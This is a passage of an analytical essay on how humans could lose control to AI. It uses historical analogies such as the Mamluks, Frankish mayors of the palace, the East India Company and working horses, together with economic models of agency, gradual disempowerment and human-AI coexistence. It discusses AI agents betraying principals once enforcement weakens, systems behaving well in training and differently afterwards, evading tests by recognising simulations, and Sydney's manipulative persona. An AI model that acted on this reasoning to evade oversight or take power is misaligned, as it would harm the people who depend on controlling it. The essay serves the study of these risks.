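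Other causes could also explain these cases. According to *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, nine of the ten rivalries with alliances led to war, compared with three of the six without them. This is suggestive, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12 percent of the time. Some cases may also be misclassified. Levy, for example, argues that Germany in 1914 feared Russia's growth more than it wanted to replace Britain as the leading world power.

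Even if the count were perfect, it would not show how often a stronger newcomer takes control, because it records whether war broke out, not who won. France attacked the rising Hapsburgs in the 16th century, and a century of Hapsburg supremacy followed. England challenged the Dutch Republic in several naval wars, but according to the case file, the Dutch remained dominant. In the late 15th century, Portugal and Spain avoided war by dividing their overseas claims with the pope's help.

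Organski's point about satisfaction applies fairly well to AI. An AI system with its own aims would come to power after humans had divided up property and authority, and the existing order might offer it very little. Developers have some influence over a system's aims, which Britain did not have over American aims. But Britain could see that Americans shared many of its institutions and profited from its trade, whereas people cannot easily check an AI system's aims.

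The comparison is much worse on timing. Let *g* be the yearly rate at which the challenger's power grows relative to the leader's. The time it takes to go from 80 to 120 percent of the leader's power is

ln(1.2/0.8) / *g*.

If *g* is 3 percent, this takes between 13 and 14 years, which is long enough for treaties and several changes of government. If the challenger's relative power doubled every year, it would take seven months. Measures of AI progress do not translate directly into power, so nobody knows which figure would be closer to the truth, but a theory based on national economies assumes the slower one.

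### Servants who take over

An AI system begins by working for someone, which makes it more like a minister, a hired army or a trading company than a rival state, which is separate from the start. The person who delegates the work is the principal, and the one who does it is the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that in common law, the agent acts subject to the principal's right of control. The article also quotes computer science's definition of a rational agent, which doesn't mention a principal. Such an agent chooses whatever action it expects will score best on its performance measure.

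The principal-agent problem is that an agent and the principal they act for have different interests, and the principal can't fully correct for this. The agent may know something the principal doesn't (hidden information) or do something the principal can't see (hidden action). The principal may also come to rely on the agent too heavily to dismiss them.

Medieval Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, trained them as soldiers and expected them to be more loyal than tribal allies. *al-Mamluk Takeover* compares the training of these soldiers, called Mamluks, to efforts to align AI. In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built up a large Mamluk regiment. He died in 1249 during a crusader invasion. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders and then, in 1250, killed al-Salih's son and heir, who had started giving important posts to his own followers. They and later Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

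The Mamluks had been loyal to the sultan who bought and trained them, but not to his family. No one could have learned this from their good service while he was alive, and the soldiers may not have known it themselves. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in a situation that training did not cover. Unlike the sultan, they can test thousands of copies of a system in a simulated change of ruler, but this helps only if the system can't tell the simulation from a real one. The comparison is weaker for motives, because the Mamluks feared for their careers and possibly their lives, and an AI system might not have such fears.

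Agents can also control what a principal learns about everyone else. In imperial China, administrators stood between the ruler and the country. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on this history to argue that AI systems that prepare decisions could make failures less visible to the public without making them rarer.

**Hidden action.** The English East India Company's voyages lasted many months, and its directors in London couldn't watch what captains did in Asia. Many captains traded for themselves between Asian ports. Erikson and Bearman mapped 4,572 of the Company's voyages between 1601 and 1833 and concluded that this private trading joined distant ports into a global network that nobody had planned.

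A simple calculation shows what it takes to keep such an agent honest. Suppose that cheating brings in *g*, the principal detects it with probability *d*, and a dismissed agent loses *v*, the amount by which the job is better than the next best option. Honesty pays if

*v* ≥ *g*/*d*.

If cheating is worth £100 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the job has to be worth at least £500 more than the alternative to deter it. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, found that the Company's contracts worked roughly this way, because permission to trade privately made a post valuable and dismissal took that value away. Salaries and the bonds employees posted in advance did little to deter cheating. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, and Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, found that monitoring was effective among more than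 half a million seafarers of the Dutch East India Company.

The calculation assumes that the principal can actually dismiss an agent who cheats. If a dismissal succeeds only with probability *e*, the condition becomes

*v* ≥ *g*/(*d* × *e*).

At *e* = 0.5, the job in the example has to be worth £1,000 more than the alternative. As *e* approaches zero, no reward is large enough. The Mamluks had reached that point by 1250, because the army that would have had to dismiss them was made up of Mamluks.

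**Dependence.** The mayors of the palace began by managing the household and estates of the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany. Over time the mayors also led armies and handed out land and offices. One family, later called the Carolingians, was dominant from 687. Charles Martel, a member of that family, governed without a king for the last four years of his life. In 751 his son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian, Childeric III, with the pope's approval and became king himself.

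The mayors held power openly. The kings could not remove them because they had no one else to carry out the order. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard described the last Merovingians as idle figures who travelled by ox cart and owned a single poor estate. He served Pippin's family and had reason to exaggerate, but the dates alone show that control passed to the mayors 64 years before the title of king did.

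### Whether the economics of agents is reassuring

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that fears of losing control to AI agents do not fit what economists have learned about agency failures. Agents take more than their principals would like, but principals still hire them because they are better off overall with an agent than without one. Hanson sees no reason why more capable agents should leave their principals far worse off than before.

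Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. He argues that Hanson's conclusion depends on courts, police and rivals that can punish an agent, and that we can't count on them to restrain very capable AI. Economists' models of agents usually assume that someone will enforce the contract, and rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent.

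The cases of the Mamluks and the mayors support Armstrong's view, since their principals had no one who could help them against their agents. Hanson's argument is stronger as long as other institutions are more powerful than the agent, as they are for most agents that economists study and for AI systems that people can still switch off. But an agent can earn ordinary profits for years under an enforceable contract and then use them to weaken enforcement.

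Enforcement also requires someone to notice a breach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares the goals people give AI systems to contracts, which never cover every situation. Human employees use custom and law to fill many of the gaps. An AI system that filled them differently could harm its principal without clearly breaking an instruction.

### One company with two principals

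The East India Company overpowered one ruler it served and eventually lost to another, so its history shows what a ruler needs to regain control of an agent. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, largely through a secret deal with one of his commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor appointed the Company as his tax collector for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which had about 20 million people. The Company was legally his agent, but it had its own army and now had his revenue as well, so he could not make it obey.

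The Company also served under a charter from the British state, and it had bought a great deal of political influence in Britain. Common Dreams, drawing on an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, reports that about 40 percent of members of Parliament owned Company shares and around one in 20 sat on its board. Parliament nevertheless brought it under control. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* treats the 1788 impeachment of Warren Hastings, its former governor general, as the moment when the state asserted its authority. The Lords acquitted him seven years later, so the trial probably mattered less than the laws of 1773 and 1784 that put the Company under government supervision. The Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858.

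Parliament could do this because it controlled things the Company couldn't replace, including the charter, the Royal Navy and the loan that had saved the Company from bankruptcy in 1773. Parliament still took 85 years from the first of those laws, and the people of India did not regain control.

The losers kept very different amounts:

| Losing side | What decided the outcome | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
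| Aztec rulers | Spanish arms, native allies and smallpox | Some local offices under Spanish rule |
| Inca rulers | Civil war, disease and the emperor's capture | Puppet rulers, and a mountain refuge until 1572 |
| Britain, overtaken by the United States | Faster American growth | Independence, wealth and, for decades, its empire |
| Merovingian kings | The mayors' hold on land and armies | The title until 751 |
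| Heirs of al-Salih Ayyub | Control of the army | A child as joint sultan for a few years |
| Mughal emperor | The Company's army and revenue | A court and a pension until 1857 |
| East India Company | Parliament's hold on charter, loans and navy | Dividends for shareholders until 1874 |

Britain kept the most because the United States did not want what Britain had. Several of the others survived for a while because the winners found them useful. The Frankish mayors of the palace needed a king to make their orders legitimate, and the East India Company used the Mughal emperor's name for the same reason. Being useful let the losers keep a title or a pension but gave them no way to regain power. They stopped being useful when the winner found another source of legitimacy, as Pippin did when he turned to the pope.

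Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A ruler who had such systems would no longer have to fear a mutiny by human soldiers, but would depend on AI for everything the Merovingians had relied on their mayors to do.

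## How people could lose control gradually, without a takeover

The Mamluks and the Frankish mayors of the palace took power from rulers who had come to depend on them. People could also lose control to AI systems that never try to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could hand over work and decisions in many small steps, until they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

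*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three kinds of disempowerment, taken from earlier work by Bales. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Takeover stories are mostly about domination. Gradual disempowerment would begin with disenfranchisement and might end in incapacitation.

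### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

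In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Pay for work makes up about 60 percent, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, the money would go to whoever controlled the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what the former workers wanted.

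Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new kinds that appear. If some large class of work still needs people, much of their argument fails. Rising wages would not prove them wrong, because in a simplified model they present, wages grow while automation spreads and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

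States depend on people too. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. AI could weaken this dependence by supplying surveillance, weapons and administration, and by changing where governments get their money.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a state can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

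(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60 percent of income, the state can raise at most 37.5 percent of GDP by taxing their work. If workers receive 10 percent, the limit is about 9 percent. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax the use of AI to make up for the lost revenue. That tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it would not make governments need workers again.

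Culture is the least obvious of the three cases. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works. If culture came to spread mainly through these systems, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human believers.

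Kulveit and colleagues offer the small early example of "Sydney," a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mainly because it fascinated people, which makes the example weaker than it looks.

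### Why each handover can make sense

People could gradually lose control even if no AI seeks resources for its own aims. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses faster and better, and its competitors follow or lose business. A government automates its defences because a rival has done so. Students avoid training for work they expect AI to do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for human workers, and few equivalent rules apply to AI.

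Sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose that 100 organizations can each gain 10 units by handing a decision to AI, and that each handover causes a loss of influence worth 15 units, shared equally among the 100. Each organization gains 10 units and loses only 0.15 from its own handover, so it does better by going ahead whatever the others do. If all of them go ahead, each gains 10 units but loses 15.

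Governments could prevent this outcome with a binding rule, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments and public opinion are also under pressure. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales. Companies also have a strong incentive to evade rules that would greatly reduce their profits.

Using one system to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But the government would no longer need people's taxes, and it could threaten to cut off the income they depended on.

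Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of important decisions. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The absolute form requires much stronger assumptions, since people would have to lose their property and public support as well as their wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

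### Rentier states as a test

The central premise is that institutions neglect people they do not need. The closest existing test is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or other resources. According to research that Kulveit and colleagues cite, people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and rulers with resource income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples.

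Oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to oil. Saudi Arabia and Oman had absolute rulers before they exported any. Venezuela had elected governments for about forty years while oil revenue funded much of the state's spending, and lost its democracy only later.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It began producing oil in the 1970s, saved much of the income in a public fund and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand a large windfall. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government needs them, and we can't infer from Norway what would happen if their work lost its value.

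Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, and the law or the threat of force can stop them from doing so. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they have almost no say in government. Slave owners also depended on people they gave no rights.

The work of citizens in these states matters much less to the government, and they receive generous benefits but have little power to change their rulers. This resembles relative disempowerment, and it has lasted for decades without becoming absolute. But the rulers still rely on human soldiers and officials, so even these states are an incomplete test of what AI might do.

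Pensioners are better evidence against the premise. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they have great political influence because they vote. People can therefore keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful, at least where most other citizens still work and expect to grow old themselves.

### Signs in conversations with AI

ChatGPT alone already has more than 800 million weekly users, and some members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This is evidence that many people have access to AI advice, but not that the advice has reduced their influence over their own lives.

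For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential to distort actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

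Another Claude model rated the conversations and found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At the rate for beliefs, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of use.

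The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

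In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs up more often than average, which fits the idea that people can hand over their judgement willingly. But they gave much lower ratings where they had come to regret their actions.

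The rates are rough estimates. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could often rate moderate cases as severe and still meet that standard. Because these cases are so rare, even a few mistakes could change the rates substantially. The data also come from a single company's chatbot, and the team could not follow users across conversations.

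A larger limitation is that these data are about individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about institutions. The data would not capture a firm that replaced its entire staff with AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the individual and institutional levels might be linked. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, and if the work they do with AI reflects their own values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

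### Whether people would resist

People might fight back long before they lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens the loss of control but omitting feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI, with different results in the United States, Europe and China. He adds that fear of very advanced AI could transform politics before such AI exists, and might prevent its development.

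Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. His complaint about assuming uninterrupted progress applies better to another model he discusses, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which explicitly excludes outside disruptions. Gradual disempowerment could continue despite many interruptions, provided that people handed over more control than they took back in the long run. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

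The screenwriters' strike also supports Kulveit and colleagues' premise. The writers had bargaining power because studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for human writers. A strike loses its force once employers have one, so resistance would probably work best early, when the danger is hardest to see.

Differences between countries could also help, since one country might keep people in charge where others failed. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if keeping people in charge slows growth, the countries whose citizens have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies.

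### Votes, laws and ownership

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies run by AI and considers the objection that these companies would gradually disempower people by accumulating wealth. It answers that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and could share out the gains through tax credits or a basic income. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that law and politics lack the capacity to regulate autonomous AI and are already helping to legalize forms of power beyond human control.

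The example of pensioners supports the optimists, since votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which this protection fails because robots become legal persons and then outnumber human voters. A legislature could prevent that by refusing to give machines the vote.

It would be harder to prevent a situation in which only humans vote, but their representatives rely on AI to draft laws, explain them and predict their effects. Elections could still remove an unpopular government, but they would be much less useful for changing how the AI systems worked if no candidate understood those systems well enough to propose an alternative.

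Ownership might offer another safeguard, because people who own AI systems could collect the profits and give the orders. But Millidge (2025), cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

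The risk is that people own assets that grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. Suppose that people own half of all wealth and it grows by 5 percent a year, while the other half, which AI systems control, grows by 30 percent. After ten years, people's half is about 1.6 times its original size and the other half is about 13.8 times, so people own only about 11 percent of the total. But this calculation assumes that people own none of the fast-growing part. Unlike landowners, whose wealth was in land when factories were growing faster, people today can buy shares in AI companies. AI systems can also own property only if the law lets them.

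The aristocracy is also a less alarming precedent than it may seem, because it lost power over several generations, kept much of its wealth, and could block most legislation in the House of Lords until 1911. Millidge's point applies more strongly to control than to income. Owners who can't follow what their systems are doing face the principal-agent problem and may have little choice but to accept the systems' advice. Ownership is also very unequal, so a few owners could keep control while most people lost it.

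### Low influence and permanently lost influence

Losing influence would be much less serious if people could get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore separates people's present influence from the probability, *Q*, that they avoid losing it permanently once a dangerous process has begun.

People's current influence and *Q* can differ widely. Citizens under a short-lived military government may have almost no influence but a good chance of recovering it. A society that still makes all its own decisions could have a low *Q* if it were dismantling every means of managing without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating work to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people have realistic ways to change the arrangement.

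To see what *Q* depends on, suppose that people have already lost most of their influence. Each year they have a small chance *a* of regaining it and a small chance *b* of losing the last realistic means of doing so. Then *Q* is approximately

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 3 percent and *b* is 1 percent, people have a 75 percent chance of recovering. If *b* rises to 9 percent because skills and institutions are decaying faster, their chance falls to 25 percent, even though their present influence is the same.

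Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated how quickly governments that rely on very advanced AI might lose the ability to govern without it. In the simulation, officials keep responding to visible crises and neglecting long-term problems, and each crisis leaves them more dependent on AI. They pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to challenge AI decisions and guaranteeing attention to important issues delays that point to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it.

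Sahoo chose the mechanisms that produce the decline and did not measure them in any real government, so these dates are not forecasts. The delay could matter more than he suggests. If people have a 3 percent chance each year of reforming the system, they have about a 40 percent chance of doing so within 17 years and about 60 percent within 30.

To regain control, people would need practical knowledge as well as the legal right to overrule AI. The Polar Inuit relearned how to build kayaks only because visitors still knew how. If every country handed the same work to AI and let the same skills disappear, no one would be left to teach them.

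## Whether humans could live securely beside a more capable successor

Losing influence would matter less if a more capable successor had lasting reasons to leave people alone, pay them or respect their property. Most of the reasons writers have proposed would keep people alive and perhaps comfortable, but few would leave them in control.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Humans could wipe out many species but have never tried to. An optimist can explain this by mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference. Bees pollinate crops, so people have a selfish reason to protect them. Jellyfish sting, but swimmers find it far easier to move to another beach than to clear the sea. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Even a predator and its possible prey can coexist peacefully. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The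 wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone.

On this view, extermination is a tiny share of all interactions between species, and nothing suggests that AI would be an exception. A more capable successor could destroy humans more easily, but it could also avoid them or work with them more easily, so greater ability alone would not make destruction more likely.

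Nearly all the peaceful pairs in this count need different things, so the count doesn't show what happens when species compete. Suppose humans share the planet with a million other species, compete for land with 10,000 of them and drive out half of those. Then 99.5 percent of the relationships are peaceful, but a species living on land that people want has an even chance of being driven out. AI companies design their systems to do human work, and data centres need electricity and land, so people's position is more like that of the wild mammals that lost their habitat to farms than that of plankton.

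Greater ability is not neutral between rivals either. Let *e* be what it would cost a successor to get rid of humans, *a* what it would cost to work around them, and *v* the value of the land and energy it would leave them by doing so. Working around them is cheaper as long as

*a* + *v* < *e*.

Suppose *e* is 100, *a* is 10 and *v* is 5, so that tolerating people costs 15 and removing them costs 100. If the successor becomes able to do everything at a tenth of the cost, tolerating people costs 6 and removing them costs 10. After another tenfold improvement, tolerating them costs 5.1 and removing them costs 1, so removal is cheaper. The improvements reduce *a* and *e* in the same proportion but leave *v*, the value of the land, unchanged.

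An optimist can reasonably reply that a capable successor might find better sources of energy than the ones people use, which would lower *v*, and that even a few desperate people can do a lot of damage, which keeps *e* high. Both replies are more convincing if the successor is somewhat ahead of humans than if it is far ahead. A successor's indifference to humans would not guarantee their safety, since people have destroyed countless rainforest plants and animals that they had nothing against.

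Mutual benefit might only give people the position of the well-kept horses and dogs in Butler's letter. Avoidance would leave them more freedom, because they could go on governing themselves wherever the successor did not want to be. But they could not stop it from wanting more space later.

### Trade with a stronger partner

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) thinks this is because nobody can tell an ant what a job is or what it pays. Ants could otherwise be worth hiring. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. They could also inspect pipes and scrub the outsides of skyscrapers. AI systems can talk to people, so the same communication problem would not arise.

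Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, which would make humans less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which may suit the stronger party better than killing it. But the most the stronger party would give in return depends on how much trouble the creature could cause, and humans could cause less trouble for a more capable successor.

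The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to promise more, because it applies even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that a human and an AI can each spend an hour making either machine parts or meals:

| | Parts per hour | Meals per hour | Parts given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| AI | 200 | 100 | 2 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as the human at making parts but only 25 times as productive at making meals, so the human should cook. If a meal trades for 1 part, the human gets 4 parts for an hour of cooking, instead of the 2 they could have made in that time. The AI gives 4 parts for the meals, but would have made 8 fewer parts if it had cooked them itself. Both gain at any exchange rate between 0.5 and 2 parts per meal.

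The human can therefore earn at most 8 parts an hour, because the AI will never trade more than 2 parts for a meal it could make itself. This limit stays the same however rich the AI's owner becomes.

In the example so far, land and energy are free. Suppose instead that the land and energy needed to keep the human alive for each hour of work could run another AI for an hour. That AI's owner could pay up to 200 parts for them, and the human at most 8. Being able to cook four meals an hour doesn't help a person who can't afford the land that grows their food. The human could outbid the AI only if the AI needed more than 25 times as much land and energy. AIs may need that much for a while, but engineers can make them more efficient, whereas a human body will need about as much food as it does now.

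Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* extends the argument to a whole economy. Its author, Matthew Barnett, starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* (machines, buildings and roads) and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* *L*^a *K*^b *W*^c, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. AI that can do every human job counts as extra labour. If labour and capital both grow *m* times while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *m*^(−c).

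With exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages by half, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. If AI multiplied before anyone could build factories and roads to match, so that labour alone grew a thousandfold, wages would fall to about 6 percent of their old level.

Barnett thinks wages could rise for years after AGI arrives, because AI would also speed up invention. He is pessimistic about the long run, since land is limited and invention must eventually slow. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, but these odds are his own guesses and don't come from the formula.

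### What happened to working horses

Working horses have already been through something like this. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how new technology was good for them for centuries. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as it could pull in a cart, and cheaper transport brought more cargo. Then the railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 there was one. But passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that machines created work for horses.

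The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually took over nearly everything that horses did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces the change on American farms. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million working animals and more than 4.5 million tractors. Each mature horse had eaten the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding horses and mules, on and off farms, took 93 million acres of crops in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the difference to grow food and fibre for people, which had become a more valuable use of the land than feeding horses.

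As tractors spread, hay fell to half its 1910 price by 1930. Cheaper hay slowed the decline of farm horses but did not stop it, probably because a horse also needs a stable, a vet and hours of a farmer's time, and tractors did not make these much cheaper.

Horses and tractors seemed to coexist on American farms for a long time. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. But by Olmstead and Rhode's estimate, tractors already supplied about 65 percent of the pulling power on farms, because the large farms had bought them first. The number of farms that still used horses therefore greatly overstated how much of the work horses did.

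Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection, but others did not. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to slaughter for animal food, and that the share had reached 49 percent by 1956. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, nearly all kept for recreation. They may well live more pleasantly than plough horses did, but there are far fewer of them, and they live well only because people enjoy having them.

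*What about the horses*, an optimistic essay about wages, argues that people will fare better than horses did. AI might be a thousand times as good as a human at programming but only twice as good at economics, so people could specialize in the work where they lag least. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Above all, people own the AI systems and will spend much of the income from them on things that other people make or do.

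Specialization is the weakest of these points. One reader of the essay replied that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. If AI can be copied that quickly, people aren't needed to fill a shortage of AI labour, and their work has to be worth the cost of supporting them. The essay acknowledges that people could produce more and still earn less if AI made their products cheap enough.

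Ownership is a much better answer. A farmer whose labour has lost its value can still be rich if he owns the tractor and the land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the related point that people may need income other than wages, since no economic law guarantees enough jobs or sufficient pay. But people's security would then depend on property rights or public payments, and on whoever enforces them, rather than on their usefulness.

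### Law and property

Robin Hanson thinks property rights could be enough for humans to live securely. In *Prefer law to values*, he argued in 2009 that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a law with them that both sides accept. He compares the robot future to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their savings. If robots use the same law among themselves as with people, those savings should buy humans a "comfortable if not central place", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*.

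Hanson's point about using the same law matters most, because a shared law gives the strong a reason to protect the weak. If AI systems rely on property rights to deal with one another, taking what humans own might lead every AI to doubt that its own property is safe. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently.

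Suppose AI systems could gain 3 units by seizing everything people own but would lose 100 if they stopped trusting one another's property rights. They should hold back if the seizure has more than a 3 percent chance of destroying that trust. The human share would also shrink as the AI economy grew, so there would be less reason to take it.

The strong can often make an exception that threatens only the weak. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The federal government still forced most of the Cherokee out a few years later, and white Americans kept trusting their own title deeds because everyone could see who the exception was for. A rule that applied only to biological humans would be just as clear to AI systems, and could bring the chance of a general collapse of trust well below 3 percent.

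Shared law protects people best while AI systems are numerous, distrust one another and would have trouble agreeing on whom to exclude, and much less if a few systems dominate or can coordinate easily. Under Hanson's plan, people would also have to settle for comfort without control, like retirees in a foreign country. Even if he is right that the two could live in peace, the successor's values would still matter, because people would do better beside one that cared about them than beside one that only respected their property.

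### Giving AI systems rights

In most of these proposals the danger comes from AI, but Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that people would also have reason to strike first. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, models humans and AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, though both would be better off at peace. People may want to switch off or retrain an AI whose aims differ from theirs, and the AI may want to disable them first.

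A human promise to leave AI systems alone would not solve this, because people could break it once they felt threatened. *Beyond control*, a summary of the article, notes that such a peace could collapse after the slightest shift in the balance of power. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would not help much either. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, profitable deals, so each side would have something to lose by fighting.

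A simple version of the calculation shows what the peace would depend on. Let *t* be what an AI gains each year from trading with people, δ the chance that the relationship survives from one year to the next, and *w* the one-time gain from winning a conflict, after its costs. Peace pays if

*t* / (1 − δ) > *w*.

If *w* is 50, δ is 0.9 and *t* is 6, trade is worth 60 and the AI keeps the peace. If *t* drops to 4 because people have less to offer, trade is worth only 40 and the AI no longer keeps the peace, even if the laws, courts and contracts haven't changed.

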